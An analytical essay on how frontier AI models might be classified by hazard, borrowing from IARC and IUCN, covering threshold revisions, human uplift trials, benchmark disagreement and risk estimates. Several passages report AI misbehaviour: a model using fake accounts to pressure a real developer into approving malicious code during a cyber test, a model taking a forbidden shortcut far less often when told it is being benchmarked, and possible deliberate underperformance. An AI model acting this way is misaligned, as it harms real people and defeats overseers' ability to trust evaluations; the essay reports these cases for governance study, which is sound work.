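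The Commission may find it hard to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold of 10^25 operations. One reason to raise it is that more companies will pass it with fairly ordinary models as chips get cheaper. But improved training methods also let companies build an equally capable model with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it.

The EU defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises every time a company releases a better one. A model that matched the best in 2025 could fall short of the definition in 2027 without becoming any safer. OpenAI's framework avoids this problem by comparing the help a model gives with weapons to the help available from 2021 tools. Similarly, IUCN doesn't move a species out of the Endangered category just because others are now doing worse.

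California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions of terms such as "frontier model", but only the legislature can change them. The state also requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

### When a company loosens its own rule

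Companies revise their frameworks much more often than governments change laws. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Some changes made the policy stricter, such as one in April 2026 that gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

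Anthropic (2026) dropped the best-known commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy when it released version 3.0 in February. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed the change on stronger competition and the lack of effective regulation.

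In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led Anthropic's revision of the policy defends it and says that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI thinks on balance that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep, but fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider the commitment broken.

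GovAI is right that a false promise is worse than none, since governments and customers may rely on it. The critics have the stronger argument about timing. A promise to pause matters only when pausing is expensive, and the company withdrew this one as competition made pausing more expensive. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

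A company that rewrites its thresholds just as its models approach them also makes its classifications impossible to compare. If last year's model was above a threshold and this year's is below it, an outsider can't tell whether the model is safer or the threshold is higher. IUCN's practice suggests an easy remedy. For at least a year after any change, the company should classify each new model under both the old and the new criteria, and say whether a different result comes from the model or from the criteria.

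### Trying out a faster system

A better system for AI might keep the same criteria for several years, classify each frontier model before release, list models provisionally when the evidence is incomplete, and set a fixed date for review.

Claude Opus 4 is a good test case because Anthropic was unsure in May 2025 whether the model had crossed the company's lower weapons threshold. Under this system, an assessor would have listed the model provisionally, and Anthropic would have released it with stricter safeguards, much as it did. With the American limit of 240 days, the provisional listing would have expired in January 2026.

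By then Anthropic had already released Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. The assessor would have been finishing the file on a model that many customers no longer used. The work would still have been useful if each successor inherited the listing until someone showed that it didn't apply. IARC similarly lets the class a chemical belongs to count towards its classification.

There also needs to be a rule for what happens if the 240 days pass without a decision. If the listing lapses automatically, the developer gains by handing over its data slowly, but if it continues indefinitely, the assessor has no reason to hurry. The listing should therefore lapse at that point only if the developer has supplied everything the assessor asked for.

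The requirement to classify every model before release is the most likely to fail. The EU's AI Office has only a small evaluation unit, and the American species agency has missed legal deadlines because it had too few staff. A species goes unprotected while it waits to be listed, but a model waiting to be classified would stay off the market, so the delay would hurt its developer. Developers would therefore press for more assessors, which would help, and for quicker approvals, which might not. A smaller office could start by fully reviewing models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors and briefly checking the rest.

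The criteria would be easier to keep stable if they described harm rather than test scores. A criterion such as "gives a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon" could stand for years, while "scores above 70 per cent on this exam" would have seemed a distant threshold in early 2025 and is now out of date. The tests belong in separate guidance that the assessor can update every few months, as IUCN does with its guidelines. Whenever a test changes, the assessor should run a few older models through the new version to check whether the threshold has moved by accident.

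Removing a model from the list should take more evidence than adding one. A developer might show that retraining had removed the dangerous ability, and that outside testers who tried hard to restore it had failed. A single low score would not be enough, just as one good survey doesn't move a bird out of the Endangered category. A five-year wait would be too long for a product that its maker replaces within months, but two independent rounds of testing, some months apart, would serve the same purpose. Models with published weights should require even stronger evidence, because nobody can recall the copies if the decision proves wrong.

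## Can AI capabilities be tested well enough to classify?

A body can have sensible rules for revising its classifications and still lack the evidence to classify anything. IARC can rely on old studies of acrylonitrile because it is the same molecule it was in 1998, but studies of AI models go out of date as developers replace the models. Competent teams can also report quite different scores for the same model.

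### Three streams for AI

An AI version of IARC's three streams might look like this.

| Stream | IARC's evidence | AI equivalent | Strength today |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Cancer rates among exposed people | Trials in which people attempt a task with and without a model; real incidents | The most convincing, but scarce and slow |
| Tests | Animal experiments | Benchmarks and simulated tasks | Plentiful; much better at showing an ability than at ruling one out |
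| Mechanism | How the agent acts in the body | What researchers can read from a model's internals; what similar models can do | Weak, and mostly in developers' hands |

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that produces a score. High scores are more informative than low ones. A model can't easily score well without the ability being tested, unless it saw the answers in training, but it can score badly despite having the ability if the testers asked badly or gave it the wrong tools. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, therefore describes capability tests as giving only lower bounds on a model's abilities.

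### Novices in a real laboratory

The largest trial with people so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 and is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could search the internet but not use AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

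The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each came from.

The trial's three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

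The models may still have helped. In the AI group, 69 per cent of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

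The trial was also too small, because the tasks proved harder than expected. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few finished in either group that the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In IARC's terms, this is closer to "inadequate" evidence than to "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity".

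The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, was one of the trial's two funders. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design. The researchers registered their main measure of success before the trial began.

### Large effects on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices many of the same models but tested them only on computer-based tasks. Participants answered difficult biology questions and solved design problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts working without AI on three of the four question sets that both groups attempted.

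This trial had only 57 participants, and ten of them did all the written and multiple-choice work. But the effect is too large to dismiss, and it is consistent with the trial of Claude Opus 4 in which people only drafted plans and scored 2.5 times as high with the model's help. AI seems to have helped far more with answering and planning than with handling cells. In the Cambridge laboratory, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

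IARC's experts face a similar gap when an agent causes tumours in rats but studies of workers are inconclusive. They have decades of experience with chemicals that were eventually studied in both animals and people. Assessors of AI have only a handful of comparisons, so they can't yet say what a model's score on a biology benchmark implies about what a novice could do in a laboratory with its help.

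### How quickly a null result dates

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' conversations and notebooks and finds a reason for the Cambridge result other than the obvious one, which is that laboratory work takes hands-on skill that no chatbot can supply. If the need for hands-on skill were the only reason, the result might hold for better models too.

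To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a list, which is a purely computational problem. Sixty people in the AI group got far enough to request materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as asking for the right pieces, but many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

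So 41 per cent of the people who started correctly succeeded. If all 60 had started correctly and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Still, much of the failure came before the work required manual skill, at a stage where the models often gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes.

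The null result is therefore weak evidence about later models. The models in the trial were already out of date when the results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. Newer models are better at the step where many participants failed, and people are also getting better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

Shorter trials might keep up better. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A series of such comparisons could link each new model to the last one that went through a long trial. But the task was programming, and the 1.8-fold speed-up may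 not carry over to growing cells.

### When a test harms someone

Real incidents also belong in the people stream. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

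When a model reaches real systems, nobody can object that the evidence comes from an unrealistic test, but such cases are hard to find. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of earlier cybersecurity tests for them. It found three but missed a set of records containing a fourth, which was found only while staff were gathering files for METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

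That search is impressive, but only Anthropic could do it. Epidemiologists, by contrast, can look up deaths in a cancer registry that no chemical company controls. If an AI model has no known incidents, it may be safe, or its developer may not have looked for them or may have looked in the wrong files.

### One model, two scores

Benchmarks are faster to run than trials and more plentiful than incidents, but a score depends on both the model and the test setup. A model might score 100 per cent on a test of some dangerous ability with a setup adapted to it, but 70 per cent with the standard one. If the threshold were 80 per cent, the model would exceed it only with the adapted setup.

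The standard setup is fairer for ranking models, but the score from the adapted setup is more relevant for classifying a hazard, because a determined attacker would adapt the setup too.

National institutes give similar advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. It recommends grading every model's answers in the same way, but letting the instructions vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do, and recording each change and its effect. It also recommends checking whether a model has trained on the questions and whether a benchmark has become so easy that all the best models score alike.

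The guidance covers only automated tests. It leaves out trials with people, attempts to break safeguards, and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and for AI agents it mostly refers evaluators to other documents. It also includes no advice on interpreting results, so an assessor could follow it fully and still not know what a score of 80 per cent means. These omissions cover most of what a classification would depend on.

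### Models that recognise a test

Pre-release tests suggest that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model may also recognise that it is being tested, unlike a laboratory rat.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters if the model then behaves differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the result tentative. The work took a couple of days, and it tested only this one change to the instructions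 because such measurements are expensive.

This problem affects tests of behaviour most. Tests of ability are less reliable if a model deliberately underperforms, because a low score may then not mean that the model can't do the task.

Evidence from a model's internals might reveal whether it behaves differently because it thinks it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own readings of the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the records from one set of behavioural tests, these readings suggested that the model took the situation for a test and let that influence a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. But cheema fairly objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, so an assessor knows that the test results are distorted but not by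 how much or in which direction.

Anthropic and UK AISI investigated the Mythos 5 incident separately, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they had noticed they were being tested. The newer models deserve a lower classification if training explains the improvement, but not if they were only behaving well for the test.

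In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) reran the scenario in simulation. The model often gave bad reasons for thinking that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real. This rule is sensible because a developer could otherwise explain away almost any bad result from a simulated test.

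Examining a model's internals can't yet replace testing it. Engineers can estimate how often a power grid will fail from the failure rates of its generators and breakers, but a neural network has no such parts (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*). Outsiders also rarely get to look inside a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often have limited access to the model, little information about it and not much time. They propose three standard levels of access, from sending the model questions to examining its internals. An evaluator's report could then state the level of access, so readers would know what the evaluator could have missed.

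### Which version gets the label?

The glyphosate dispute was partly about whether to test the pure chemical or the weedkiller people spray, which also contains ingredients that help glyphosate get into cells. Testing an AI model on its own raises the same problem in a worse form, because users can keep changing the system with new tools or further training.

An assessor can test a model with the tools that people are likely to give it, and Singapore's institute has published advice on testing whole systems in this way. But nobody can test every combination, or test tools that don't exist yet. A classification of a model therefore has to name the tools and training it covers. IARC doesn't need a similar condition when it classifies benzene, because benzene can't be modified and still be the same chemical.

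### Evidence that nobody should publish

IARC's working groups rely on public studies so that anyone can check the evidence, but some evidence about AI would be dangerous to publish. If an unreleased model found a weakness in the cryptography that protects the internet, publishing the method would let outsiders judge the model's abilities properly, but it would also help attackers.

Secret evidence can still be checked. The developer could show the method to a government's cybersecurity agency, which could confirm that it works without revealing it. The public would then have to trust the agency instead of the company, which is better but still far from IARC's standard.

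For routine tests, Canada's AI safety institute recommends "selective disclosure", according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators would publish their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive questions about weapons or hacking, and ways to get around safeguards. They also have reason to keep questions secret because a later model may train on them and learn to pass the test, a problem toxicologists don't face when they publish studies of a chemical.

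### Do independent evaluators agree?

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one openly available model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published the scores they obtained in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*:

| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
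| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The institutes shared their code and results and traced the gap in mathematics to small technical choices, such as the limit on answer length and how the software picked out the final number. In reading comprehension, the American team had spent more time improving its instructions to the model, and its score was almost ten points higher than the British team's. These tests were easy and had clear right answers, so evaluators are unlikely to agree more closely when they test for weapons capabilities.

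A later, harder exercise tested AI agents. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had two models carry out simulated tasks in nine languages. Some tasks invited fraud or the leaking of private data. Two other models and human annotators judged whether each agent had acted safely. The AI judges disagreed with the humans in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. For example, when an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, some AI judges passed it even though the humans had failed it.

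The annotators also sometimes disagreed with one another, for example about whether it is safe for an agent to send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Psychiatrists would recognise this difficulty, since better software can't settle what counts as "safe". Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) have since run another joint test of how agents leak data in routine use.

In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, the British, Australian and EU teams changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference to the success rate, while the choice of benchmark had the largest effect. On the easier benchmark, each model was inconsistent on about half the tasks, solving them on some of its ten attempts and failing on others. A single run can therefore mislead, and a developer that chooses the benchmark can strongly influence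 the result.

AI judges have particular trouble rating how harmful a model's answers are, which is the question that matters most here. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, compared the harm ratings that five AI judges and a main judge gave to models' answers. The rank correlations were between 0.42 and 0.58, where 1 means two judges put the answers in the same order. One judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, rated answers from other GPT models about eight points above the other judges' average, compared with one to three points for other companies' models. A panel that bars a company's staff from voting should probably also avoid using that company's models as judges.

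None of these exercises required the institutes to decide whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, so the results can't be used to calculate a kappa for that decision, which is the number a regulator would most want.

### Hazard tiers or risk estimates?

What should a label mean when the evidence is this uncertain? Companies' thresholds are mostly hazard tiers, which sort models by what they can do. A risk estimate would also include the likelihood and severity of harm.

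The case for hazard tiers is that assigning them requires less information. An assessor can test a model before release without estimating how many terrorists will use it. A developer also can't get a lower tier for its model by assuming that attackers will be few or make little effort. The tier still applies if the developer removes a safeguard or someone steals the weights.

The case against classifying AI systems by capability is that capability tests don't measure the risk people care about. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also makes this point. A hazard tier doesn't account for good safeguards, and it can't show whether ten moderately capable models on the market are worse than one very capable model in a locked laboratory. Caputo and colleagues stress that the public bears the combined risk from every company, which no single company's framework measures.

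One memo proposes common tiers based on expected harm. For example, regulators might accept an 85 per cent chance of a minor harm and a 1 per cent chance of a serious one, but reject chances of 95 per cent and 5 per cent respectively. Assessors would use numbers where they can, representative scenarios where they can't, and capability tiers only as a last resort. The memo suggests starting with cyberattacks, because organisations already report them and AI will probably cause small ones before large ones. It describes loss of control as much harder to quantify.

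Wisakanto and colleagues propose producing the numbers by adapting probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to trace the chains of events that could damage a reactor and estimate the probability of each. For AI, they recommend broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of exact probabilities, with the evidence and assumptions recorded beside each estimate. They acknowledge that the usual method depends on failure records, which AI lacks, and on systems not developing new ways to fail. Wisakanto also helped write the Oxford memo, so the two proposals are not fully independent.

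Risk estimates seem practical for ordinary cybercrime but premature for biological weapons. An estimate for biological weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice and how many people would try. The best trial so far is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to more than double the success rate, and the number of people who would try is mostly guesswork. A company that disliked the estimate could change one of these guesses, much as Canadian officials could keep a shark off the endangered list by counting only what fishers would lose. Setting the threshold for a hazard tier also takes guesswork, but assessors don't have to repeat it for every model.

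### An imaginary model

As an illustration, suppose a developer submits a model called Heron, and assessors must decide whether it gives novices substantial help in making a known biological weapon. They have the following evidence.

| Stream | Evidence about Heron | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| People | A trial of an earlier model found no significant difference; no known incidents | Inadequate |
| Tests | 62 per cent on a laboratory troubleshooting test with the standard setup, 88 per cent after a week of adapting it; experts average 70 per cent | Limited or sufficient |
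| Mechanism | The previous model is already classified as probably dangerous; internals suggest that Heron recognises many tests | Limited or strong |

The assessors now combine the grades as IARC does, with inadequate evidence from people and limited evidence on mechanism. If they use the standard score, they might call the test evidence limited, which puts Heron in Group 3, "not classifiable". If they use the adapted score and call the test evidence sufficient, Heron goes into Group 2B, "possibly dangerous".

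IARC can also place a chemical in Group 2A if there is strong evidence that it belongs to the same class as known or probable carcinogens. Heron's predecessor is probably dangerous, so Heron belongs in 2A if successive versions count as a class. The same evidence can therefore put Heron in three different groups, depending on a week of engineering and on what counts as a close relative, and IARC's table has no rule for either.

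The adapted score is the better guide because attackers can also spend a week adapting Heron. Using that score rules out Group 3. IARC's experts disregard some kidney tumours in male rats because the mechanism that causes them doesn't operate in people. Similarly, the signs that Heron recognised the test give assessors a reason to disregard its low score, since it may have performed below its ability.

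Heron would be very hard to place in Group 1, which normally requires sufficient evidence from people. That evidence would have to come from a new trial lasting months or from an actual attack. By the time a trial ended, the developer would probably have replaced Heron or connected it to laboratory software, and the assessors would have to decide whether the result still applied. Outsiders also couldn't check the scores if the troubleshooting questions were secret.

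A risk estimate for Heron would be no more certain. Suppose one to ten groups a year would try to make a weapon, Heron raises each group's chance of success by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, and a successful attack would kill 1,000 to 10,000 people. Multiplying the low figures gives one expected death a year (1 × 0.001 × 1,000), and multiplying the high ones gives 1,000 (10 × 0.01 × 10,000). That range is too wide to guide a decision about releasing the model. But if a filter stopped nine out of ten attempts to misuse Heron, both ends of the range would fall by 90%, while Heron's hazard group would stay the same.
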